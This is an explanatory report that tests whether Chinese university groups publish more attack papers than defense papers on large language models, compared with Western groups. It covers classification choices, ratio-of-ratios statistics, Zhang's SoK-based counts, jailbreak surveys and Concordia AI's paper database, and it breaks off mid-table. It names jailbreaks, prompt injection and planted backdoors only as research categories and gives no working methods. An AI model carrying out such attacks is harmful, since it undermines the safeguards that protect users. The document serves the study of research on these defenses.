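# Do Chinese universities publish more AI attacks than defenses, compared with Western universities?

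## The claim and how it can be tested

Chat models such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model with no further training will attempt almost any request, including requests for help with a crime. Developers therefore train the model to refuse certain requests, and many also run separate filters that check the user's input before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *大语言模型越狱攻击* ("Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models"), a survey from Xi'an Jiaotong University, traces this weakness to a mismatch between the model's role as a service and the values it should uphold. Roughly, the model is meant to help its users but must also refuse some of their requests.

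Companies and universities look for such weaknesses through red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. They often report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result, as judged by a person or another model. Red teaming tests a model's robustness, which is how well it keeps behaving as intended under hostile or unusual inputs. *Survey of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, from a Chinese-language journal, covers jailbreaks and three other kinds of attack: prompt injection (input that overrides the developer's instructions), indirect prompt injection (the same thing, hidden in a document or web page that the model reads) and backdoors (secret triggers that someone plants in the model, usually during training).

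Some observers claim that Chinese university groups publish far more attacks on AI models than defenses, and that they differ in this from Western groups. Testing that claim means counting papers, and the count depends on many decisions about how to classify them.

### Attack, defense and benchmark papers

An attack paper's main contribution is to find, demonstrate or improve a way to make an AI system fail or misbehave. A defense paper's main contribution is to prevent, detect or reduce such failures, or to prove, within stated limits, that they cannot happen. A benchmark paper contributes a test set or test framework, and counts as neither unless stated otherwise. The attack-to-defense ratio is the number of attack papers divided by the number of defense papers in a given sample.

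*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) cites a clear example of each kind. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of paper that organizes existing research on a security topic.) *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* is an attack paper that presents a way to bypass the refusal training of well-known models. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* is a defense paper that presents a method that flags hostile inputs by measuring how improbable their text is under a language model. *JailbreakBench* is a benchmark paper that provides an open test framework on which other researchers can compare their methods.

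The labels describe what a paper contributes, regardless of why it was written. *SoK* presents exposing vulnerabilities as a way to strengthen safety in its ethics statement, and attack papers commonly give the same justification. That may well be right, but a paper that contributes a new jailbreak is still an attack paper.

### Three versions of the claim

The statement that Chinese universities "publish a lot of attacks" could mean that they publish many attack papers (volume), that they publish more attack papers than defense papers (ratio), or that their ratio of attack to defense papers is higher than that of Western universities (distinctiveness). Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

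China's research output alone makes the volume claim close to certain. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorted language-model papers from 77 leading computer science conferences by country and found that China ranked second to the United States from 2019 through 2024. A country with that much output will produce many attack papers and many defense papers. China's position in safety research looks weaker. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, covers about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. American organizations had authors on 30% of them, European organizations on 18% and Chinese organizations on 12%. ETO adds that Chinese authors tend to be less prevalent in safety research than in AI research as a whole, though its data omit articles that appeared only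 in Chinese.

An attack-to-defense ratio above 1 at Chinese universities would not be surprising either. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) found 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper in a worldwide sample, so Chinese groups could publish more attacks than defenses without differing from groups elsewhere.

Only the distinctiveness claim is considered here. It compares research groups at mainland Chinese universities ("Chinese university groups") with those at universities in North America, Europe or Australasia ("Western university groups"). Companies, state laboratories and Hong Kong universities belong to neither category.

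Nobody appears to have published a test of this claim against data. The closest sources each provide about half of what a test would need. Zhang sorts 1,162 papers into attacks and defenses but gives no breakdown by country. Xia and colleagues and ETO report countries but don't separate attacks from defenses. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) sorts a dataset of Chinese papers by research direction but includes no Western papers for comparison. The claim is therefore an impression, though it may be correct.

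### What 人工智能安全 covers

Translation complicates any such check because English has two words, safety and security, where Chinese has one, 安全 (*anquan*). Concordia AI, an organization that promotes safe AI development with a focus on China, explains that 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety (protection against broadly harmful consequences, such as accidents and misuse) and AI security (preventing others from attacking and compromising AI systems). The newsletter ChinAI uses "Safety/Security" in its translation *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

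This affects which papers are counted. A researcher who collects Chinese work under 人工智能安全 will find many papers that an English speaker would classify as computer security, while a search for "AI safety" at Western universities will return more work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Attacks are a common topic in computer security, and Zhang finds that security conferences are considerably more attack-heavy than general AI conferences. Comparing the broad Chinese list with the narrow Western one would therefore tend to produce a higher ratio of attacks to defenses for China, even if both sets of universities published the same mix of work.

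The line between AI safety and AI security can be awkward to draw. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that Peking University researchers discovered inputs that made DeepSeek's R1 model reason without stopping. The model said nothing harmful, but it used up computing time. In English, this is a denial-of-service security problem and arguably not a safety problem, while the Chinese term 人工智能安全 clearly covers it.

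A narrow definition doesn't remove the difficulty. Concordia AI aimed to cover only safety, so it excluded the protection of model weights, data security and the physical security of facilities. But it included robustness to adversarial attack, the subject that attack papers fit best.

English-language researchers disagree about the boundary nearly as much. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, with a definition of safety centered on highly capable systems, and compared the labels with an earlier classification by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, only 27.3% met the narrower definition. Another 31.0% were classified as reliability and explanation, and 32.1% as general machine learning. Silva also classified work on the robustness of image classifiers as reliability, but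 work on the robustness of language models as safety. A university strong in computer vision would therefore have a lower attack total, because attacks on systems such as traffic-sign readers would not count as safety papers.

Narrower terms carry the same risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a Chinese standard under which red teaming requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly. The questions cover 31 safety and security risks, with priority given to the political security of the regime. A paper that builds such a bank is a benchmark paper by the definitions above, but a keyword search could count it as an attack paper if its title includes "red teaming". *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) quotes the US standards agency NIST's definition of robustness, a system's ability "to maintain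 its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", and finds it unclear whether Chinese sources use exactly the same definition.

A practical way to test the claim is to choose the topics first, such as jailbreaks, backdoors and the defenses against each, and then use the same list to search for papers from Chinese and Western universities in both Chinese and English.

### Counting choices that move the ratio

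**Mixed papers and benchmarks.** Many papers present an attack and then propose a fix. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) combines attack methods, defense methods and evaluation in one framework. Zhang classifies a mixed paper by its dominant contribution, or as "Other" if none dominates. Benchmarks, datasets and surveys also go in "Other", which the analysis excludes. This rule is sensible, but applying it takes judgment. For example, Zhang counts tools that help people evade facial recognition as attacks because they technically defeat a recognition system, but others might call them defenses because they protect the person being filmed.

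The defense column has its own uncertain edge. *Constitutional AI*, a well-known paper on training a model to be harmless, appears in the reference list of *SoK* among works on jailbreaks. Is it a defense paper? It aims to prevent misbehavior, though it has no particular attack in view. The same doubt applies to work on making models forget harmful data, which the newsletter AI Safety in China lists among recent Chinese papers. Silva's counts show how much depends on the answer. The classification found 422 papers on red teaming, 124 on safeguards, 127 on adversarial robustness and 398 on alignment training. Simple division gives very different ratios according to how one groups them:

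| Counted as attack | Counted as defense | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming (422) | Safeguards (124) | 3.40 |
| Red teaming (422) | Safeguards and adversarial robustness (251) | 1.68 |
| Red teaming and adversarial robustness (549) | Safeguards and alignment training (522) | 1.05 |
| Red teaming (422) | Safeguards, adversarial robustness and alignment training (649) | 0.65 |

Silva did not design these categories to separate attacks from defenses, so none of the four figures measures the field. But the papers are the same in every row, and the ratio still ranges from more than three attacks per defense to fewer than one.

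A paper can have authors in several countries, so the comparison needs a rule for assigning papers to countries. ETO counts a paper for a country if any author works there. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025), which maps research on AI regulation, assigns papers by the corresponding author, who handles correspondence about the paper. Concordia AI requires a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors" and identifies research groups by the last two or three names on a paper, since senior researchers usually sign last. A first-author rule would use the person who did most of the work, often a doctoral student. The results would differ most for papers that students and junior staff write with a senior professor abroad.

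Under an any-author rule, a joint paper by Tsinghua and Stanford counts as both Chinese and Western, which usually brings the two attack-to-defense ratios closer together. In a hypothetical example, Chinese-only papers include 100 attacks and 50 defenses, a ratio of 2, while Western-only papers include 75 of each, a ratio of 1. Adding 50 joint attacks and 50 joint defenses to both sides lowers the Chinese ratio to 1.5 and leaves the Western ratio at 1, halving the gap. Joint papers are better counted as a third group with its own ratio.

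Xia and colleagues count Hong Kong separately, while Concordia AI includes work from the University of Hong Kong in its account of Chinese research. By 2024 Hong Kong ranked fourth in the world for language-model papers, so counting it as Chinese could change the result noticeably. The Chinese University of Hong Kong also has a mainland campus in Shenzhen, and a program that matches on the words "Hong Kong" would wrongly assign that campus's papers to Hong Kong.

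**Preprints or accepted papers.** A preprint is a paper that its authors post online without waiting for peer review. Concordia AI includes both preprints and published papers. Silva includes only papers from the main tracks of conferences, which excludes workshops and the special tracks for datasets and benchmarks. If reviewers favor one kind of paper, that kind will make up a larger share of accepted papers than of preprints. Language also affects which papers a sample includes. The journal survey of attacks and defenses that opened this section has an English abstract, so an English-language index could include it, but the index would miss a Chinese article without one.

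The choice of source list has shown a larger effect on the ratio of attacks to defenses than any other choice. Zhang drew papers from the bibliographies of 16 SoK papers, and the ratio within a single bibliography ranged from 0 to 34.4. The lowest came from a review of a privacy technique, which cited 31 defenses and no attacks. The highest came from a review of how researchers evaluate one class of attack, which cited 172 attacks and 5 defenses. Each ratio is accurate for its own bibliography but describes very little beyond it.

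The balance of attack and defense papers also varies by conference. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) covered more than 400 papers from six leading venues over three years. About 74% of those at machine learning venues dealt with defense, against 40% at computer vision venues. If all the remaining papers were attacks, the attack-to-defense ratios would be about 0.35 and 1.5, a fourfold difference. These figures predate chat models becoming the main subject of this research. A country whose researchers do more vision work would look attack-heavy for that reason alone. This may apply to China, because Xia and colleagues found that Chinese language-model research leans particularly toward models that handle images as well as text. A fair comparison would match papers by topic and venue before comparing countries.

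### The ratio of ratios

Once the counts exist, a single number can express the comparison. Write A₁ and D₁ for the Chinese attack and defense papers, and A₂ and D₂ for the Western ones. The ratio of ratios is

R = (A₁/D₁) / (A₂/D₂)

An R of 1 means that Chinese and Western groups publish the same number of attacks per defense. An R of 2 means that Chinese groups publish twice as many per defense as Western groups, and an R of 0.5 means half as many. R does not depend on the total number of papers from each side, so it tests the distinctiveness claim separately from volume.

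Small samples make R jump about by chance, so it needs a margin of error. The usual method works with the natural logarithm of R, because ratios are lopsided (a halving and a doubling are equally large changes, yet 0.5 lies closer to 1 than 2 does) and logarithms make them symmetrical. Chance variation in the logarithm of a count has a variance of roughly one divided by that count. Log R is built from the logarithms of four counts, two with a plus sign and two with a minus, and if the counts are independent their variances add. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is then

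SE(log R) = √(1/A₁ + 1/D₁ + 1/A₂ + 1/D₂)

The smallest count contributes the most to this sum, so a study with thousands of attack papers but only a few dozen defense papers is as imprecise as a small study.

Suppose a researcher labels 180 papers from each side and finds 120 attacks and 60 defenses in the Chinese sample, against 110 and 70 in the Western one. The ratios are 2.00 and 1.57, so R is 1.27, meaning the Chinese sample has 27% more attacks per defense. The reciprocals of the four counts add up to 0.0484, whose square root gives a standard error of 0.22 for the logarithm of R, which is 0.241. Going 1.96 standard errors either way, the conventional width for a 95% interval, and converting back from logarithms gives a range for R of about 0.83 to 1.96. The data are therefore consistent with a Chinese ratio nearly twice the Western one or somewhat below it, so 180 papers from each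 side are too few to distinguish a difference of this size from chance.

If the proportions stayed the same, the interval would just exclude 1 at about 575 papers per side. But samples vary, so a study of that size would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time if the true R were 1.27. Raising that chance to the customary 80% would take roughly 1,175 papers per side. A true R of 2 or 3 would be detectable in a much smaller sample, so a claim that Chinese groups publish *far* more attacks per defense should not be hard to confirm if it is true.

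The formula accounts only for chance, and it treats each paper as an independent draw. In practice, a laboratory that finds one successful attack often writes several papers about variations on it. Concordia AI attributes a substantial portion of the Chinese papers in its dataset to 11 research groups, and this clustering makes the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives. Random labeling errors make the two samples look more alike. In the invented example, mislabeling 10% of attacks as defenses and 10% of defenses as attacks would lower R from 1.27 to about 1.21. Errors that are more common for one country's papers, for instance because the labeler reads Chinese abstracts less well, could raise or lower R, and a larger sample would not correct them.

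### Which causes could explain a difference

Chinese universities might publish more attacks than defenses for four reasons. Attacks may be easier to produce, conferences may accept them more readily, benchmarks may give higher scores for a high attack success rate, and Chinese chat models may be easy to attack. All four could be true even if Chinese universities do not differ from Western ones.

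A factor that multiplies both groups' attack-to-defense ratios by the same number can explain why attacks outnumber defenses, but it can't explain a difference between countries, because that number cancels in R. Suppose both ratios would otherwise be 1.0, but attack papers take less work to produce and this doubles both. Each ratio rises to 2.0 and R stays at 1. If the effect doubles the Chinese ratio but raises the Western one only to 1.6, R becomes 1.25. Adding the same number of attack papers to each side can also change R. Fifty more on each side of the earlier example would lower it slightly, from 1.27 to 1.24.

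The low computing needs of attacks can therefore explain a difference between countries only if computing power is scarcer at Chinese universities than at Western ones, or if Chinese researchers respond more strongly to the same scarcity. Chinese and Western groups submit to many of the same conferences, so conference reviewing could explain the difference only if an acceptance benefits researchers differently at home. Benchmarks are mostly public, so Western groups can chase the same scores. Western groups can also exploit the weakness of Chinese models, which seems the most local of the four explanations. Several leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters and run them, so a laboratory in Pittsburgh can attack DeepSeek about as easily as one in Hangzhou can.

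Good evidence that computing power is scarcer in China would make it more plausible that Chinese universities publish a higher ratio of attacks to defenses than Western ones. But some other difference between the countries might offset the effect of that scarcity, so only a count of attack and defense papers from both groups can settle whether the ratios differ.

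## Attack and defense papers in the field as a whole

The worldwide figure of 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper comes from the most detailed count of the field. Zhang, a researcher at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, made the count for a May 2026 position paper. In it, Zhang argues that AI security research should reward work on defenses more, but does not call for fewer attack papers or equal numbers of each kind. This view gives Zhang some reason to look for an imbalance, but readers can check the totals because Zhang released the data and listed the counts for each source.

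### How Zhang counted

Zhang started with 16 SoK papers on AI security and privacy, dated 2018 to 2025. Most came from leading security conferences, and two were preprints that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had accepted for 2026. SoK papers review fairly mature topics, so their bibliographies should include most of the work that specialists consider important.

The labeler then classified the cited papers by hand, looking first at each paper's title and its description in the SoK, and turning to the abstract only if the label was still unclear. Zhang used much the same definitions of attack and defense papers as above, but also counted a paper as an attack paper if its main contribution was to evaluate a way of exploiting a vulnerability. This widens the attack category a little, because a paper that tests an existing attack without inventing one can qualify.

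This procedure is quick, and the purpose of most papers in the field is clear from their titles. But the title of a paper that covers both attacks and defenses may mention only one of them, and a SoK author who writes about attacks will tend to describe the attack half. Zhang does not report checking how often two people would give the same paper the same label, so the error rate is unknown.

Different SoK papers often cite the same work, so Zhang matched titles and removed duplicates. That left 644 attack papers (about 55% of the classified papers) and 518 defense papers, which gives the ratio of 1.24.

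Zhang then added a second sample of survey papers, reading each survey and counting the attacks and defenses that matched its topic. The topics include language models, deepfakes, speech recognition and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data). Zhang reports 21 surveys and calculated a ratio for 15 of them. The ratios range from 0.31 to 5.13, with a mean of 2.15.

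### How stable the overall figures are

The counts for the individual SoK papers show how much the result depends on a few of them. Before duplicates were removed, the counts added up to 787 attack citations and 563 defense citations, a ratio of 1.40. Duplicates made up 143 of the attack citations (18%) but only 45 of the defense citations (8%), so the SoK papers evidently overlap more in the attacks they cite than in the defenses. Part of the reason may be that two of the 16 papers review the same attack, gradient inversion, which reconstructs private training data from the updates that devices send while training a shared model.

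Two SoK papers carry particular weight. One reviews black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query a model but cannot see inside it, and supplies 172 of the 787 attack citations. The other reviews certified robustness, meaning mathematical proof that no small change to an input will alter the model's answer. It supplies 162 of the 563 defense citations. Leaving out either one changes the ratio considerably:

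| SoK papers included | Attack citations | Defense citations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| All except black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| All except certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| All except both | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

Leaving out any other single SoK paper keeps the ratio between 1.31 and 1.49. Attacks outnumber defenses in every version, which supports Zhang's general point. The size of the surplus is much less certain, because a single review can move the ratio to 1.10, where attacks and defenses are almost in balance, or to 1.92, where there are nearly two attacks for each defense.

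A count of SoK papers is less sensitive to the large ones, and a clear majority of the 16 cite more attacks than defenses. Zhang puts the number at 11, but the paper's own table shows 12. The four exceptions cover certified robustness, differential privacy (a technique for protecting personal data), explainable machine learning and jailbreak guardrails. The closest of the 12 is a review of quantum machine learning, which cites 28 attacks and 26 defenses. Treating it as a tie would give 11, though Zhang doesn't mention doing so.

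The surveys' mean of 2.15 is an average of 15 separate ratios, while the SoK papers' 1.24 is a single ratio of totals, so the two are not directly comparable. Averaging ratios overstates attacks relative to defenses, because a ratio can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero. For example, a survey with four attacks per defense and another with four defenses per attack are equally unbalanced in opposite directions, but their ratios of 4 and 0.25 average 2.13. Averaging the ratios of the 16 SoK papers would give 4.30. Pooling the 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defenses, a ratio of 1.68, which is the fairer figure to compare with the SoK papers' 1.40.

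The survey table lists 24 surveys, of which 21 have a count of attacks, 19 have a count of defenses and 16 have both. The table gives a ratio of attacks to defenses for all but one of those 16, a survey of machine unlearning (making a model forget particular data) with 14 attacks and 68 defenses. Its ratio would be 0.21, the lowest of all. Including it would lower the mean ratio to 2.03 and the pooled ratio to 1.45.

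The median ratios are steadier, at 1.80 for the SoK papers and 1.81 for the 15 surveys. A typical review in this field therefore cites nearly two attacks for each defense.

### Four surveys of language models

Four of the surveys concern language models, the systems at the center of the claim about Chinese universities.

*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classifies both kinds of jailbreak research. It comes from researchers at Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), which is in mainland China. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) reviews guardrails, the filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. It comes from researchers at the University of Liverpool and Loughborough University in Britain, and at Université Grenoble Alpes and CSX-AI in France.

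The other two are more recent. *Jailbreaking LLMs* (Hakim, Gharami and colleagues, 2026) surveys jailbreak research from 2022 to 2025 and is in the faculty collection of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. *Prompt-Based Jailbreaking of Leading LLM Chatbots* (Knowlton and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks and defenses for well-known chat models.

| Survey | Where the authors work | Attacks | Defenses | Ratio |
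|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowlton and colleagues | Not confirmed | 25 | 31 | 0.81 |
| Yi and colleagues | Mainland China | 53 | 30 | 1.77 |
| Dong and colleagues | Britain and France | 37 | 17 | 2.18 |
| Hakim and colleagues | United States, at least in part | 41 | 8 | 5.13 |

These ratios describe what four groups of authors chose to cite. A survey's bibliography consists mostly of other people's papers, from any country, so the ratios don't measure national output and are not evidence that Chinese researchers lean toward attacks less than Western ones do.

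Those decisions differed a good deal. Yi and colleagues observe that earlier surveys classified jailbreak attacks but not defenses, and they wrote theirs partly to fill that gap. An earlier survey that covered only attacks would have had no meaningful ratio of attack papers to defense papers. Yi and colleagues sort attacks into six classes and defenses into eight, which by Zhang's counts is an average of about nine papers per class of attack and four per class of defense. By 2024, researchers had evidently tried many kinds of defense but had published fewer papers on each kind than they had for attacks.

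The survey by Dong and colleagues is about guardrails, a defensive subject, yet its ratio of attack to defense papers is above 2. It first describes six guardrail tools, including Meta's Llama Guard and Nvidia's NeMo, and discusses how to deal with made-up facts, unfairness and loss of privacy. It then covers attacks that get around guardrails and defenses against those attacks. Seventeen defense papers seems few for a survey of this kind. Zhang counted only directly related papers, so the total may leave out much of the survey's earlier material. A broader definition of defense could bring the ratio below 1.

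Hakim and colleagues report that attacks are well ahead of defenses, with advanced automated attacks succeeding 90–99% of the time on open-weight models. A bibliography with five attack papers for each defense paper is consistent with that conclusion, but the imbalance could have contributed to the conclusion as well as resulted from it. The ratio also rests on only eight defense papers, and five more would have reduced it from 5.13 to 3.15.

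Surveys of membership inference show even more clearly how scope determines the ratio of attacks to defenses. Zhang's table lists 64 attacks and 35 defenses for the 2022 survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, a ratio of 1.83. It lists 17 attacks and 54 defenses for the 2023 survey *Defenses to Membership Inference Attacks*, a ratio of 0.31. The ratio fell because the second survey was about defenses, not because the research changed in the intervening year.

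### A database of attacks

A large sample can have the same problem. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks analyzed 932 papers on language-model security from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026. That is nearly as many as Zhang classified, from a much shorter period. But they took the papers from the company Promptfoo's database, whose scope they describe as "explicitly attack- and vulnerability-focused".

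Of the 932 papers in the database, 863 (93%) mention at least one attack on a running model, according to a language model used to extract the attacks. This is not the share of language-model security papers that are about attacks, because defense papers also describe attacks to test their methods. The database was also built to collect vulnerabilities, so a paper that only proposes a protection is less likely to be included.

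Iyer and colleagues compared their database with the 102 preprints cited in a separate survey of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). Of these, 76 fell outside the database's stated scope, including defenses, other surveys and papers on general-purpose models. The remaining 26 were attack papers, but the database contained only eight of them. The database therefore deliberately excludes most of the surrounding literature and also unintentionally misses many attack papers.

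An attack-focused list suits the study's purpose, which is to check whether public benchmarks cover the known range of attacks. But such a list could give a false impression of Chinese research. Someone who follows Chinese work through a list of jailbreaks and vulnerabilities will see many attack papers and few defenses, but would see the same pattern for American or German work there.

### Before chat models

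Attack papers already outnumbered defense papers before research on chat models began. Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from, began in the mid-2000s and became common in the late 2010s. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 80 papers on the subject and found that 54% dealt only with attacks, 35% only with defenses and 11% with both, so about 65% covered attacks and 46% defenses.

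They report mixed papers separately, so their figures show how much a labeling rule can change the ratio of attack papers to defense papers. Counting mixed papers on both sides gives a ratio of 1.41, and leaving them out gives 1.54. Counting them all as attacks would give 1.86, and counting them all as defenses would give 1.17. A rule like Zhang's, which assigns each mixed paper to its dominant side, would give a ratio between those last two. All four ratios are above 1 and in much the same range as the pooled SoK figures, but this agreement is only loose support because the papers are again one group's selection on one topic.

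### Whether a young field needs more attacks

Zhang attributes the surplus mainly to incentives, such as the stricter standards defenses have to meet and the greater resources needed to build them. But a new field may also need more attacks than defenses for a while, because researchers have to learn how a system fails before they can protect it. Defenses built too early may be weak or guard against the wrong threat.

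Zhang takes this objection seriously and finds some support for it in the SoK papers. Research on certified robustness, for example, depends on earlier attack research, which showed what a proof of safety would have to rule out. Attack research can also show that a danger is smaller than people thought. One of the two reviews of gradient inversion found that some threats were weaker than earlier papers suggested.

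The reply is that several areas of the field are no longer young. Researchers have spent years cataloging adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that make a model err), membership inference and ways of copying a model, and another attack in these areas may be worth less than a better defense. Zhang adds that if the surplus of attack papers were a feature of the early stage, it should have shrunk as the field matured. Attack and defense papers were both rare and close in number until about 2015. They began to diverge around 2016, and the gap widened from 2017 to 2022 and was largest in 2021.

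This argument is weaker than it looks, because the gap between attack and defense papers can widen as the field grows even if their ratio stays the same. For example, if one year had 62 attacks and 50 defenses and a later year had 248 and 200, the gap would grow from 12 papers to 48, but the ratio would still be 1.24. Zhang plots the number of papers per year but does not give yearly ratios, so the widening gap could reflect growth alone. The gap does count against the idea that defenses were catching up in absolute numbers, but only a rising yearly ratio would show that the field was becoming more attack-heavy.

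The counts for recent years are also inconclusive. Both series fall after 2022 and the gap narrows, but Zhang warns against taking this as a real change. SoK papers take time to research, write, review and publish, so their bibliographies contain little recent work. Most jailbreak research came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the trend mainly describes an earlier period, when much of the research dealt with image classifiers and similar systems. By contrast, the corpus that Iyer and colleagues used contains three papers from the first half of 2023 and 305 from the first half of 2026, though some of that growth may come from how Promptfoo collects papers.

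Iyer and colleagues also measure maturity more directly, by the share of reported attacks that are new. This share peaked at 26.9% in the second half of 2023 and then settled at about 18%. It is only 11% for methods of generating attacks, and they conclude that this work has moved from discovery to refinement. The share is 34% for attacks that disrupt a service and 40% for attacks that extract private information. They caution that the true shares may be higher, because their software misses lesser-known attacks more often.

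These figures fit a compromise that Zhang also considers plausible, in which some topics still need attacks to map the threats while others would now benefit more from defenses. On that view, no single ratio is right for the whole field, and a university that specializes in a new topic would have good reason to publish more attacks than one that works on an old topic.

A second objection is that too few defenses are put to use. Many published defenses slow a system down, reduce its accuracy or require new hardware, and more papers would not solve those problems. Zhang accepts that this may be true in some areas and widens the paper's recommendation to include engineering and maintenance. But Zhang still sees a need for more public research, because protections that stay inside companies don't add to shared knowledge. The objection also means that a low number of defense papers doesn't prove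 that little defensive work is going on.

### No record of the authors' countries

Zhang acknowledges that citations in SoK papers and surveys show how reviewers present a field, which may differ from what the field produces. The sample also concentrates on security and may miss work on safety and alignment. Zhang suggests that a larger study could take papers from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and sort them by topic automatically.

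None of these counts records where the authors work, which is the main limit on using them to compare countries. The corpus that Iyer and colleagues used also contains only papers in English. The counts can still serve as a rough baseline, because ratios between about 1.1 and 1.9 are ordinary for the field. A Chinese ratio in that range would not by itself set Chinese universities apart.

Adding the authors' institutions to Zhang's public dataset could take the comparison further. If a fifth of the 1,162 papers came from Chinese university groups and half from Western ones, and each paper were an independent draw, there would be about an 80% chance of detecting a Chinese attack-to-defense ratio at least 1.55 times the Western one. That is enough to test whether Chinese groups publish *far* more attacks per defense, though only among the papers that SoK authors chose to cite.

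## What Chinese universities publish on AI safety

Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese papers on AI safety. Unlike Zhang's counts, it includes the authors' institutions. However, it sorts papers by research direction rather than into attacks and defenses, so it gives only indirect evidence about the attack-to-defense ratio.

### How Concordia AI built the database

Concordia AI's 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* covers papers from April 2023 to May 2024. It includes only papers on frontier models, which are mainly large general-purpose models but also include AI models for scientific research. This rule excludes both attacks on small image classifiers and defenses of them. Concordia AI acknowledges that the rule leaves out many papers relevant to safety, but accepts this to keep the list clearly defined.

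The six research directions come largely from the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher:

| Direction | What it covers | Example from the 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Controlling what AI systems tend to do, and making their actions beneficial | Making a model forget unwanted material (Fudan University) |
| Robustness | Resilience to outside interference | Attacks through images on chat models (Tsinghua University and the company RealAI) |
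| Systemic safety | Wider risks, such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes | Hidden marks that identify AI-written text (Fudan University) |
| Monitoring: evaluations | Detecting hazardous abilities as they emerge | A benchmark that includes tests for power-seeking (Tianjin University) |
| Monitoring: interpretability | Explaining a model's internal workings | Reading beliefs from a model's internal activity (Peking University) |
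| Monitoring: other | Further work, such as trojans and calibration | None |

These directions do not separate attacks from defenses. Making a model forget dangerous material is a defense that belongs to alignment, while deepfake detection, also a defense, belongs to systemic safety. "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor, so backdoor papers should fall under "Monitoring: other", yet the report presents a backdoor attack as an example of robustness research. Counting the robustness papers as attacks would therefore include some defenses and could miss attacks that Concordia AI put elsewhere.

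Concordia AI also identifies the key groups behind the papers. A group qualifies if at least one member was an "anchor" author (one of the last two or three names) on three or more papers in the database. In May 2024 Concordia AI found 11 key groups, down from 13 in October 2023, when the bar was much lower. It dropped five groups that had published too little relevant work, merged two at Tsinghua that had the same leader, and added four.

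Most of the 11 groups, but no more than eight, are at universities, including several at Tsinghua, Peking and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities. Two others belong to companies, ByteDance and Microsoft, and one is the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The two company groups are Chinese only in a loose sense, since ByteDance is a Chinese company whose safety researchers were in the United States, and Microsoft is an American company with a research laboratory in China.

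### Growth in papers and research groups

*The State of AI Safety in China* reports an average of 6 papers a month over seven months of 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the following six months. Concordia AI's review of 2024, *AI Safety in China* (2025), extends the database to mid-December 2024 and reports about 7 papers a month for 2023 and 18 for 2024, which implies a total of roughly 270.

The rate held steady during 2024, and Concordia AI thought interest might have leveled off. Growth seems to have resumed afterwards. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Concordia AI's chief executive, Tse (2025), wrote that the number of Chinese papers on frontier safety had more than doubled over the past year. The latest edition of the full report is from July 14, 2026, according to the archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter. The research directions discussed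 here are from 2023 and 2024, and the mix may have changed since.

The number of key groups rose from 11 in May 2024 to 24 in December. University laboratories account for most of the increase, though the number of company laboratories also rose from two to five. Concordia AI suggests that more Chinese researchers are making frontier safety a main focus. Some of the rise may reflect the longer period covered by the database, which grew from about 13 months in May to about 20 in December and gave professors more time to publish three papers.

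Shanghai AI Laboratory produces roughly one in ten of the papers, according to ChinaTalk's article *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. It is a state laboratory, so it falls outside the comparison of universities.

Leaving out the laboratory's papers could change the attack-to-defense ratio, but only by a limited amount. Suppose 100 Chinese papers include 55 attacks and 45 defenses, a ratio of 1.22, and the laboratory wrote ten of them. Without those ten, the ratio would be 1.00 if they were all attacks and 1.57 if they were all defenses. The actual change would almost certainly be smaller, because the laboratory is unlikely to publish only one kind of paper.

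### Why the choice of denominator matters

Alignment was the largest research direction in the 2024 edition, and Concordia AI found that work remained concentrated on alignment and robustness through the end of that year. This is some evidence against the idea that Chinese safety research consists mostly of attacks, but it does not rule it out, because the largest of six directions may still contain less than half of the papers.

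It also says little about the attack-to-defense ratio, which ignores papers that are neither. Take an invented database of 100 papers, with 40 on alignment, 30 on robustness and 30 on other subjects. Suppose that 18 of the robustness papers are attacks and 12 are defenses, and that the other subjects contain neither. The same database then gives three quite different impressions:

| What is measured | Calculation | Result |
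|---|---|---|
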